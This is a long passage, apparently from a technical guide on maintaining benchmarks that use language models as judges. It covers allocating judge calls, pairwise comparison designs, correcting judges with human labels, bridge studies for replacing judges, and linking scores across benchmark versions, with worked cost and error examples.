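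Saha and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 answers. Two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored each answer 30 times on each of four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The researchers then simulated new calls by drawing from these stored scores. With 50,000 calls, the largest error on any answer was 16% to 36% lower than when the calls were split evenly. They estimate that the method saves about half of the calls. In four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, 50,000 calls split unevenly did at least as well as 100,000 split evenly, and in the other four they did somewhat worse.

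The method is useful only for maintainers who can pay for many repeats. The first phase used about 20 calls per answer out of a full budget of 50. When the researchers shortened the first phase to about 11 calls, the advantage had disappeared by 50,000 calls. A benchmark with three or eight repeats per answer would end before the method had good estimates of the variances.

Dividing calls in proportion to variance also doesn't make a leaderboard average more precise. The variance of the average of two scores is a quarter of the sum of their error variances, which is 0.025 for both splits in the table. The best split for an average is proportional to the standard deviations, here 2 to 1, or 67 and 33 calls, and it reduces the variance only to 0.0225. Dividing calls in proportion to variance is worthwhile when every score matters, for example when each answer has to pass or fail, but not when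 readers see only the mean.

### Testing on fewer items

Early methods for shortening tests worked very well on questions with short answers. Hugging Face reports that HELM could have produced nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%. It used item response theory to choose questions that represent the rest. If the 100 questions were drawn at random instead, the score of a model that gets 70% right would have a standard error of 4.6 points.

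Flash-HELM reduces testing by running it in stages. Every model first takes a short version of the test, and only the best continue to a more thorough one. The maintainer in the worked example could give 40 reasoning models 50 items each, then give the top ten the remaining 450.

| | Answers | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 models on 500 items | $2,020 | $440 | $2,460 |
| 40 models on 50 items, then ten on 450 more | $657 | $143 | $800 |

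This saves two-thirds of the whole budget, whereas even a free judge would save only 18%. However, the ranking below tenth place is rough, because a win rate from 50 items has a standard error of up to 7 points.

The savings are much smaller for agents. Hugging Face describes a filter by Ndzomga that keeps only tasks with past success rates of 30% to 70%. It makes a test 2 to 3.5 times cheaper and preserves the ranking when the harness changes or newer models are added. This would cut the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's original $40,000 cost to between $11,000 and $20,000, compared with $400 for a hundredfold reduction.

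The difference arises partly because an agent's result on a single task varies more from run to run, and each task requires a long and expensive series of steps. Agent tests are also already short. CORE-Bench Hard uses 45 research papers, so a hundredfold cut would leave less than one. Some benchmarks require contestants to train a new model for each task, and Hugging Face reports no general way to shorten these benchmarks.

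Adaptive testing, long used in exams for people, chooses each question according to the answers so far. In the Rasch model, the information a question gives about a contestant's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. This is highest, at 0.25, when the contestant has an even chance of answering correctly. A contestant with an ability of 1 has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −2, so that question gives only 0.045. One well-matched question therefore gives as much information as five or six questions that easy.

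Adaptive testing is harder on a living benchmark because the method needs to know how difficult each item is, and several contestants must answer a new item before its difficulty can be estimated. If an item leaks, its old difficulty estimate becomes wrong, and the test will overestimate a model that has seen the answer. Adaptive testing also makes a run slower, because the judge must grade each answer, or at least each small batch, before the program can choose the next items.

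### Comparing models of similar strength

The same formula applies to pairwise comparisons, with *p* as the chance that one model beats the other. For two equal models, *p* is 50% and the formula gives 0.25 for each comparison. If two models are 400 Elo points apart, the stronger one wins 91% of the time and the formula gives 0.08, about a third as much. At 800 points, it gives 0.01.

A maintainer can therefore save money by comparing a new model mainly with its neighbors on the leaderboard. In the worked example, the maintainer could find a 41st contestant's approximate place by comparing it on 50 items with five contestants spread widely across the leaderboard, then compare it on the other 450 items with its five nearest neighbors. The two steps together would cost $55, while comparing it with all 40 opponents would cost $440. Artificial Analysis uses a pairing scheme for GDPval-AA (see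 "Checking whether two published scores can be compared").

If the maintainer compares only neighboring models, though, the estimated gap between first and last place is the sum of all the gaps in between, and their errors accumulate. With ten models and an independent standard error of 10 points on each of the nine gaps, the gap between first and last place has a standard error of 30 points. A few direct comparisons between distant models reduce this error.

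### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Skipping comparisons is safe only if their results can be inferred from the rest. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges can prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, so the third result can't be inferred from the first two. These non-transitive preferences come partly from the judge's sensitivity to the order of the answers and partly from inconsistent reasoning.

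If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons, their ranking on a leaderboard with one reference model will depend on which model is the reference.

| Reference model | Win rates against it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, C 40% | A, B, C |
| C | B 60%, A 40% | B, C, A |

Suppose model A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, so none is better than the others overall. If the maintainer compares only A with B and B with C, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks A first and predicts that it will beat C 69% of the time, but A actually wins only 40%. Skipping a different pair would put B or C first.

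The 2025 study found that rankings based on one reference model depended heavily on which model was used. Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings gave more stable rankings. In the example above, this method would correctly rate the three models as equal. But maintainers want to avoid the expense of comparing all pairs.

Better prompts don't seem to solve the problem. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 had strongly non-transitive preferences, and earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with only limited improvement. *ELSPR* instead proposes removing inconsistent examples from a judge's training data.

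Before choosing a cheap design, a maintainer can test whether its predictions match the results of direct comparisons. Comparing all ten pairs among the top five contestants on 100 items costs $22. If the direct results differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain, the maintainer should use several reference models or compare all pairs among the leaders.

### Judging several answers in one call

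A judge can also score a whole group of answers in one call, which avoids paying to process the same answer again for every pair. In the worked example, a call with ten answers of 1,000 tokens each would have 11,000 input tokens and cost 2.7 cents if the output stayed at 500 tokens. Judging all 45 pairs separately, each in only one order, would cost 49.5 cents. The group call gives less information, since ten scores contain only nine independent differences, and the judge has to process much more text at once.

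Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, applied this approach to rerankers, programs that sort search results by relevance. The judge scores ten documents at a time, and a Bradley-Terry model combines the scores into one ranking per query. Later calls to the judge focus on neighboring documents whose order is uncertain, especially those near the top of the list and those it has rarely compared. The judge also checks each document against five yes-or-no criteria, and an item response theory model uses the answers to put all queries on one scale.

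The full procedure cost $3.72 per query on a set of 97 queries. To find out how much of this was necessary, Schmidt and colleagues randomly discarded part of the stored judgments and recalculated the ranking. The results for the 2019 queries, where the changes were larger, were as follows.

| Judgments kept | Cost per query | Rank correlation with the full ranking | Largest change in a system's score (scale 0 to 1) |
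|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.72 | 1 | 0 |
| 50.2% | $1.87 | 0.987 | 0.009 |
| 35.0% | $1.33 | 0.969 | 0.026 |

At half the cost, only about one of the 153 pairs of systems changed places, and neither reduction reversed a pair that the full data clearly separated. This shows that the procedure collected more judgments than its ranking needed. Schmidt and colleagues compared the cheaper ranking only with their own full version, so the result doesn't show whether the cheaper ranking is correct. The full version has better support, since it agreed with expert assessors at NIST on every pair of rerankers that the assessors' grades clearly separated. The researchers all worked at Cohere, which sells two of the 14 rerankers they tested.

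Rerankers all sort the same documents, so the judge can also grade those documents once. A new reranker then needs no further calls to the judge, whereas a new chatbot writes new answers that the judge must grade. Adding documents still means fitting the statistical model again, which can change the scores of the existing documents.

### Correcting a cheap judge with human labels

Instead of paying for a better judge, maintainers can have people grade a small sample of answers and use it to correct the cheap judge's average. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, set it out for verdicts of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail):

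$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

The first term is the judge's average on *N* answers that only the judge has graded. The second is the average difference between the human verdict *s* and the judge's verdict *s̃* on *n* other answers that both have graded.

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 5,000 answers. People grade another 100 and pass 72, while the judge passes 80 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected score is 70%. If the judge wrongly passed ten of the 100 answers and wrongly failed two, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.4 points. The 100 human grades alone would give a standard error of 4.5 points, and it would take about 170 of them to reach 3.4 without the judge.

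With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Later versions of the method avoid this by averaging the corrected score with the plain human score, giving the human score more weight when the judge is less informative.

The main expense is human labels. Each contestant needs its own set, because a judge may score one model too high and another too low. At $5 per human verdict, Saha and colleagues' example price, 100 labels for each of 40 contestants would cost $20,000, compared with $440 for the judging. In fields such as clinical text, the labels also have to come from experts, as Unell, Dullerud and colleagues note in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*.

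Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of each label by modeling the judge's two kinds of error. Let θ be the share of a contestant's answers that are failures. The judge flags a true failure with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a good answer with probability FPR (the false positive rate). The share of answers it flags is then

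$$P(\text{flagged}) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

The method finds the values of all three quantities that best fit the human and judge verdicts together. It allows only error rates that are plausible given the human labels, by default the middle 75% of the range estimated from those labels. This range narrows as more human labels are added.

In the main experiments, on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this constraint reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Estimating the error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 110 labels instead of 100, and a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 143. The gains were largest when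 labels were scarce.

The constraints can also introduce an error if they exclude the judge's true error rates. If a judge flags 14% of answers and has a TPR of 90%, the formula gives a failure rate of 10.6% with an FPR of 5%, but only 5% with an FPR of 10%. For a contestant that rarely fails, a small error in the FPR can therefore halve the estimate. The method also handles only pass-or-fail verdicts, not scores from 1 to 10.

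### The limit when the judge is no better than the contestant

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.

With unlimited judge verdicts, the best correction makes each human label worth

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

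labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. A perfect judge would have a ρ of 1 and make further labels unnecessary. Doubling the value of each label requires a ρ² of one half.

An example shows why a judge that is no better than the contestant can't exceed that limit. Suppose a contestant gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches all the bad answers, its mistakes must all be good answers that it fails. It then fails 200 answers, only half of which are bad. That gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a τ of 1.8, so 100 human labels are worth 180. If the judge misses some bad answers, its verdicts are even less informative. More generally, when a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the contestant, at most half of its "fail" verdicts can be right, which keeps ρ² at or below one half as long as the judge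 does better than chance.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the savings were usually smaller than this limit. Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Shen and colleagues used similarly favorable pairings in their main experiments, where an 8-billion-parameter model judged a 0.5-billion-parameter one and a 70-billion-parameter model judged a 7-billion-parameter one.

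Without correction, a judge weaker than the models it compares can even reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. On the 15 questions that A gets wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer, so it agrees with A on 95 questions. It agrees with B on only 85, because B is right on more of the questions the judge gets wrong.

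High agreement with people doesn't rule out such errors. If a judge matches human verdicts 90% of the time, its average score for a model can be up to ten points too high or too low. In the worst case, it rates one model ten points too high and another ten points too low, so only a true gap of more than 20 points guarantees the right order. To guarantee the right order when the gap is two points, the judge would have to match people more than 99% of the time.

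The limit is less strict when grading is easier than answering. A judge with an answer key or a precise rubric may correctly grade answers it could not have written. Suppose a model passes half of a difficult test, and the judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers. Then ρ² is 0.64, and each human label is worth 2.8 labels without a judge. But human labels are most useful near the top of a leaderboard, where the gaps between models are small, and those models are also the most likely to be as good as the judge.

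## Replacing the judge

A judge that grades well when a benchmark launches may grade poorly two years later, even if it hasn't changed, because the newer models it grades give different answers. The judge's provider may also withdraw or alter it. In each case, maintainers need to know how much a replacement would change the scores.

### Withdrawal and silent changes

When a provider withdraws a judge, the stored verdicts remain, but the maintainers can no longer use that judge to grade new contestants or test how consistent it was. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2* that many image benchmarks rely on OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, although OpenAI keeps changing that model and could withdraw it.

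Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that hosted models sometimes drift without notice. They ran all their tests within five weeks, so their results can't show how often this happens. A maintainer can watch for drift by regrading the same 200 stored comparisons every month, which costs $2.20 each time at the worked example's price of 1.1 cents per call.

Some verdicts will change even if the judge model stays the same. The judge that Grynets and colleagues used changed 16.2% of its repeated verdicts at temperature 0. With a judge that unstable, about 32 of the 200 verdicts would change in an ordinary month, and more than about 43 changes would suggest that the model itself is different.

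### GenEval's scorer fell behind the image models

GenEval, a popular 2023 test of image generators, has 553 short prompts, such as "a dining table." A program trained on ordinary photographs detects the objects in each image, and another model identifies their colors. When GenEval came out, this fixed scorer matched human judgment on 83% of images.

Kamath and colleagues later collected 23,226 human verdicts on images from eight models. These are the results for six of them, in percent, with differences calculated before rounding:

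| Image model | GenEval's scorer | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | +3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | +7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | +8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | +17.7 |

People rank Gemini first, but the scorer ranks it third, probably because newer models' images look less like the photographs the detector was trained on. In one Bagel image, the detector mistook a dining table for a bench.

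The drift also hid how close the best models were to saturating the benchmark. The researchers class four models as state of the art (Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini). When these models received longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, people gave them 95% to 97%, but the scorer gave them only 80% to 87%, which made them seem to have more room for progress than they did.

*EPIC* (2026) found similar errors with a different check, in which GPT-5.5 passed 190 of 227 images that GenEval's scorer had failed. The check covered only those images, so it couldn't detect bad images that the scorer had passed.

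General-purpose judges also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision model by asking each whether an image matched its prompt. Each generation agreed well with people on images from models released before it, but less well on images from later models. Asking separately about each object, attribute and relation reduced this decline.

Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges trained to grade text. On a set of mathematics problems, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models lost accuracy when they graded answers from newer, stronger ones. Judges trained on the newer answers also did somewhat worse on the older ones, but they lost less accuracy. A judge trained on recent answers is therefore the safer choice for a leaderboard that includes both old and new models.

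### How judges differ

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench they measured agreement with human preferences. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, they reported Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time, κ is 0.6. Position bias is how far the win rate of the answer shown first is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

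| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.841 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.875 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.283 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.606 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.578 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.289 | 19.2 points |

These judges have very similar agreement on MT-Bench, but their results on JudgeBench differ greatly. Llama ranks fifth of the 21 by κ on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A maintainer should therefore test a candidate on the kind of question the benchmark contains. Newer judges aren't always better. GPT-5.4 mini came last on MT-Bench, behind GPT-4o mini, which is 20 months older, although the researchers had turned off the newer model's reasoning.

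High agreement can also overstate how well a judge tells good answers from bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement on MT-Bench is 84.9%, but its κ is only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the two verdicts were equally common, correcting for chance would still leave a κ of about 0.70. Ties probably explain part of the remaining difference, since the 84.9% excludes pairs that people considered equal.

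A judge can be very consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency on repeated prompts, 0.992 out of 1, yet answers in one position won about 69% of its comparisons. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal this bias, so a maintainer also has to swap the order of the answers.

The evidence on whether model judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, padded answers with harmless filler. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. A judge may therefore show little bias toward ordinary long answers but still favor deliberately padded ones.

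Judges may also favor models from their own family. Grynets and colleagues recommend using a judge from another family when a test compares vendors, though their own chatbot test doesn't do this. The first section's scores from five models that graded one another allow a rough check. GPT-5.2 rated its own answers 0.76 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6's on the 10-point scale, while the three judges from other companies rated GPT's answers 0.07 points below Claude's on average. Claude rated its own answers only 0.03 points above GPT's. This suggests that GPT favored its own answers, but only human grades could confirm it.

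Barring judges from grading models in their own family can introduce a new error. With all five judges, Gemini averages 8.75, GPT 8.72 and Claude 8.61. Without each model's scores for itself, GPT averages 8.73, Claude 8.64 and Gemini 8.47. Gemini drops to third because its average no longer includes scores from its own judge, the most lenient of the five, even though that judge put Gemini no further ahead of GPT than other companies' judges did. Maintainers who use this rule need to correct for each judge's leniency first.

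### Running a bridge study

A bridge study has the old and new judges grade the same answers, so any difference in the grades comes from the judges. It has six steps.

1. Store every contestant's answers, along with the judge's exact version, prompt, settings and raw replies. Yang and colleagues show why the raw replies matter. In an experiment where judges debated each other, their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a win for answer A. They hadn't saved the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of a large gain in accuracy came from the debate.
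2. Choose a sample of items and use the same ones for every contestant. Include weak and strong models from each major family.
3. Grade the sample twice with each judge. The differences between a judge's two passes show how much disagreement to expect from chance.
4. Have people grade part of the sample without seeing either judge's verdicts.
5. Compare the average shift, the ranking, the shift for each model family and the spread of scores.
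6. Regrade all stored answers with the new judge, start a new version of the benchmark, or reject the new judge.

If the old judge is no longer available, the maintainer can use its stored verdicts in place of one of its two passes, but can't measure its consistency unless someone repeated some of its calls earlier.

In the worked example, a sample of 50 items for 40 contestants contains 2,000 comparisons. Judging them in both orders costs $44 per pass, or $176 for two passes with each of the two judges. Human verdicts on 300 of the comparisons, at $5 each, cost $1,500. The human grading is the main expense, since regrading all 500 items costs $440. A small sample saves more on a benchmark like PaperBench, where grading a single paper costs $66 or more.

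Fifty items are enough to estimate the average shift across models but not the shift for a single model. If the judges disagree on 20% of verdicts, one model's shift has a standard error of about √(0.2/50), or 6 points. With 500 items, the error falls to 2 points. Averaging the shifts of ten models from one family would also reduce the error to about 2 points, if the judges don't disagree on the same few items for every model.

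### When one model gains 2 points and another gains 10

Suppose a new judge raises model A's score by 2 points and model B's by 10. The average shift is 6 points, so a maintainer might subtract 6 from every new score to make it comparable with the old ones.

| | Old judge | New judge | New score minus 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| Model B | 64 | 74 | 68 |

The correction leaves A's score four points lower than on the old scale and B's four points higher, with B still ahead. Subtracting any other number would also leave B ahead, because it changes both scores equally. A straight-line formula could reproduce both old scores only with a slope of −3, which would mean that higher new scores imply lower old ones.

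Separate corrections for A's and B's families would work for those two models, but not for a new contestant from a third family. If the new judge gives that contestant 72, the old judge might have given it 70, 62 or something else.

The maintainer can use the human grades to decide which judge to trust. If people score A at 71 and B at 74, the old judge scored B too low, and the maintainer should regrade everything. If people score A at 70 and B at 65, the new judge scores B too high, and switching to it would make the leaderboard worse.

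### What happened in five judge upgrades

Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026) tested three upgrades within families of open-weight models. The old and new versions scored the same 220 to 300 research proposals. The table gives the average score shifts, in standard deviations (SD).

| Upgrade | Average shift | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | Higher scores overall |
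| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | A different order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | The same score for 93% of proposals |

Gemma's average shift was small because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, but 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest. Some of the turnover in the table is noise that also appears when the same version is run twice. Beyond that noise, the upgrade added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

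The new Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal before giving almost all of them the same score. Counting how often it gave each score would have revealed the problem, but reading a few explanations would not. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, so a maintainer should treat a new prompt as a new judge and test it too.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls that checks for these problems in order.

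1. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good proposals from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If the two versions agree on the order less than each version agrees with itself, regrade everything or keep the old judge.
3. If they put more than 10% of the proposals on different sides of the pass mark, adjust the scores.

They set these limits after seeing most of the results, then applied them unchanged to two upgrades of hosted judges. DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 proposals, and the two versions disagreed on whether 12.5% of the proposals passed. The test's recommendation in both cases was to adjust the scores.

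On a larger set, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter, and the adjustment reduced disagreement from 33% to 19%. The small test therefore identified a real problem but underestimated its size, so it is useful for rejecting a bad judge cheaply but not for calculating a permanent correction.

Rankings of models may change less than rankings of individual answers, because averaging cancels some errors. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalized assistants, regraded 11 models with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.4 mini. Most scores on answerable questions fell. The rank correlation between the two judges was 0.66 for those questions but 0.91 for a broader accuracy measure. The broader measure probably looks more stable partly because it includes unanswerable questions, which the same keyword check scored both times.

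Regrading is the better choice if the maintainer has every answer and the new judge agrees better with people. Publishing the old scores in a separate column lets readers see what changed. If some answers are missing, a new version of the benchmark is safer than a table that mixes scores from two judges. A maintainer who also changes the items needs to keep some of them in both versions to link the scores (see "Linking scores from different versions").

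### Open-weight judges, panels and keeping the old judge

Maintainers can make replacements rarer or less disruptive, but each method has a cost.

| Method | Judging cost in the worked example | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copy of an open-weight judge | GPU time instead of token fees | Nobody can withdraw or alter it | It still ages |
| Panel of three judges | $33 per contestant instead of $11 | Replacing one judge has a smaller effect | The judges may share errors |
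| Old judge kept on purpose | $11 per new contestant | New scores match the old scale | Errors grow as contestants change |
| New judge with a full regrade | $440 for 40 contestants | Every listed score has the same judge | Earlier published scores no longer match |

Kamath and colleagues recommend open-weight judges because other researchers can reproduce the results. Open-weight judges aren't always cheaper, and a judge with fixed weights can still become outdated, as GenEval's detector did. Maintainers can retrain an open-weight judge on newer answers, but the retrained model is a new judge and needs its own bridge study.

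A panel softens the effect of a replacement. If one of three judges gives way to a model that scores 6 points higher, the panel's average rises by only 2 points. Panels are less effective at correcting mistakes, because judges often make the same ones. If the errors of *K* votes have a correlation of ρ, the votes are worth

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge. At 0.95, five votes are worth only 1.04. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

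Panels of different models also improved less than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues found that no single judge was best on all four of their datasets, so a maintainer should choose panel members that make different mistakes on the benchmark's own questions.

Keeping an old judge can make sense for comparison with earlier work. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still scores images with GenEval's original detector, which keeps its results on the same scale as older papers. But those scores may not reflect improvements that people would notice. A maintainer can report the old judge's score next to a newer one while the old judge is still available.

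### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. In version 1, GPT-4 was the judge and OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 was the reference. The judge agreed with the majority of human graders 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single person did (65.7%), and cost $13.60 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for people. But the reference was so weak that GPT-4's own answers beat it 95.3% of the time, which left little room for stronger models to score higher.

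Version 2.0 of AlpacaEval made GPT-4 Turbo both the judge and the reference. The new reference scores 50% by definition, so a model with a 50% win rate in version 2.0 can be much stronger than one with 80% in version 1. Because both changed at once, readers can't tell from the published scores how much each change mattered. A maintainer could find out by having each judge grade the same answers against each reference. AlpacaEval's software still offers version 1.

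The maintainers later began to adjust win rates for answer length, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.93 to 0.98. They also returned to an older judge, "GPT4 preview 1106", in version 0.6.2. The project's change log, tatsu-lab's *Releases*, lists this as a bug fix without giving a reason. EvalScope, a separate evaluation tool, still uses that model as its default judge for AlpacaEval but doesn't support the length adjustment, so its win rates aren't comparable with AlpacaEval's adjusted ones, even with the same judge.

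AlpacaEval is now mainly a historical record. It was last changed on December 27, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the top entry in the leaderboard data is a "null model" built to exploit the scoring. This shows the danger of leaving a known judge in place for years.

Arena-Hard-Auto version 0.1, the 500-prompt ArenaHard test mentioned earlier, uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the reference. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the arena, estimated that judging cost $25 per model, compared with $10 for AlpacaEval 2.0. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* preserves verdicts on all 500 prompts for 72 models, the best being OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024. Regrading all 72 at the 2024 price would cost $1,800, if their answers are also available.

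The developers released version 2.0 of Arena-Hard-Auto in April 2025 with new prompts, judges and reference models. Klu considers the benchmark better maintained than AlpacaEval, but scores from version 2.0 aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier version.

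## Linking scores from different versions

Maintainers can regrade stored answers when only the judge changes, but if the questions change, older models have no answers to the new ones. Maintainers then have to run those models again, leave their old scores alone, or convert scores from one version to the scale of the other. Testing specialists call this conversion linking.

Rerunning every old model is often impossible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the group's tests of AI agents, has new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in the previous version. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness, and some models had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

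The same gap appeared when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. Raschka's online gallery of language models matches 87 models to Artificial Analysis pages, and only 15 of them had a version 5 total. The gallery shows old and new scores on separate cards. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, switched to another index because version 5 covered only the newest models and could no longer show the trend since 2023.

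### Six ways to handle the old scores

Suppose the maintainer in the worked example replaces 400 of the 500 items. Each new item costs 3.3 cents per contestant, of which 1.1 cents is for the answer and 2.2 cents for judging it in both orders.

| Method | Extra cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun all 40 models on the new items | $528 | Every model is still available and unchanged |
| Freeze each score when the model enters | $0 | Scores from different dates mean the same thing |
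| Run each new model on both versions | $13.20 per new model | The old version still separates new models |
| Link through the 100 items in both versions | $0 | None of these items has leaked |
| Link through five models run on both versions | $66 | Other models' scores change in the same way |
| Fit one ability scale to many benchmarks | $0 if the scores exist | One number describes each model well enough |

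For reasoning models at 10.1 cents per answer, rerunning all 40 would cost about $1,970 and rerunning five would cost $246.

Freezing is the cheapest method, but readers have to make the comparison themselves. Running both versions in parallel works well for a few months. After that, the old version is likely to saturate or leak, which is usually why the maintainers replaced it.

Maintainers can prepare for a model's withdrawal by testing the model on the new items beforehand. METR ran a version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on its new tasks, using its old evaluation software, before the provider withdrew them. Open-weight models are safer links because anyone with a saved copy can rerun them. But they often score well below the best closed models, and a link is least reliable for models stronger than those used to build it.

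### A link through two models

Suppose models A and B have taken both versions of a test, and a newer model, C, has taken only the new one.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 45 |
| C | – | 50 |

B is 15 points ahead of A on the new version and 10 points ahead on the old one, so each new point is worth two-thirds of an old point. The line through both models is

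$$\text{old} = 40 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{new}$$

For C, this gives 40 + 33.3, or 73.3 on the old scale.

Now suppose that B's training data included some of the old questions, which raised its old score by 4 points. With the correct score of 66, the line becomes 48 + 0.4 × new, and C converts to 68. The 4-point error in B's score had raised C's converted score by 5.3 points, even though C was never tested on the old version. The error grows because C scored higher than B on the new version, where the line extends past the data. If C had scored 40 on the new version, between A and B, the error would have been only 2.7 points.

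Chance also adds error to the converted score. If each of the five scores in the table has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the standard deviation of C's converted score is about 3.9 points. More link models would reduce this error, and the maintainer should include some that are as strong as the newest contestants.

A straight line also fails near the ends of the scale. A score of 95 on the new version would convert to 103.3. Maintainers can avoid impossible scores by converting log-odds instead of percentages, as the Rasch model does. That method converts C's score to 72.8 and the stronger model's to 95.2. The stronger model's result is eight points below the straight-line result, but the two methods nearly agree for C, which is closer to the data.

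### A link through shared questions

Shared questions can link versions even after a model is withdrawn, because its old answers to them are still available. Suppose model P got 60% of the 100 shared questions right before its provider withdrew it. A new model, Q, gets 75% of those questions right and 50% of the 400 new ones. For simplicity, assume that the questions within each group are equally difficult.

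On the kept items, Q's log-odds of a correct answer are ln(75/25) = 1.10 and P's are ln(60/40) = 0.41, so Q is 0.69 ahead. P was not tested on the new items, where Q's log-odds are zero. If the gap is the same there, P's log-odds would be −0.69, which corresponds to a score of 33%.

The kept items are also the ones most likely to have leaked. If Q would have scored only 70% on them without earlier exposure, P's predicted score rises to 39%. Maintainers can check for leaks by testing whether new models do unexpectedly well on the kept items compared with the new items.

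*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that Rasch abilities and average scores rank models identically when every model answers the same questions. On one dataset, their correlation was 0.99. A Rasch model is therefore useful mainly when models have answered different questions.

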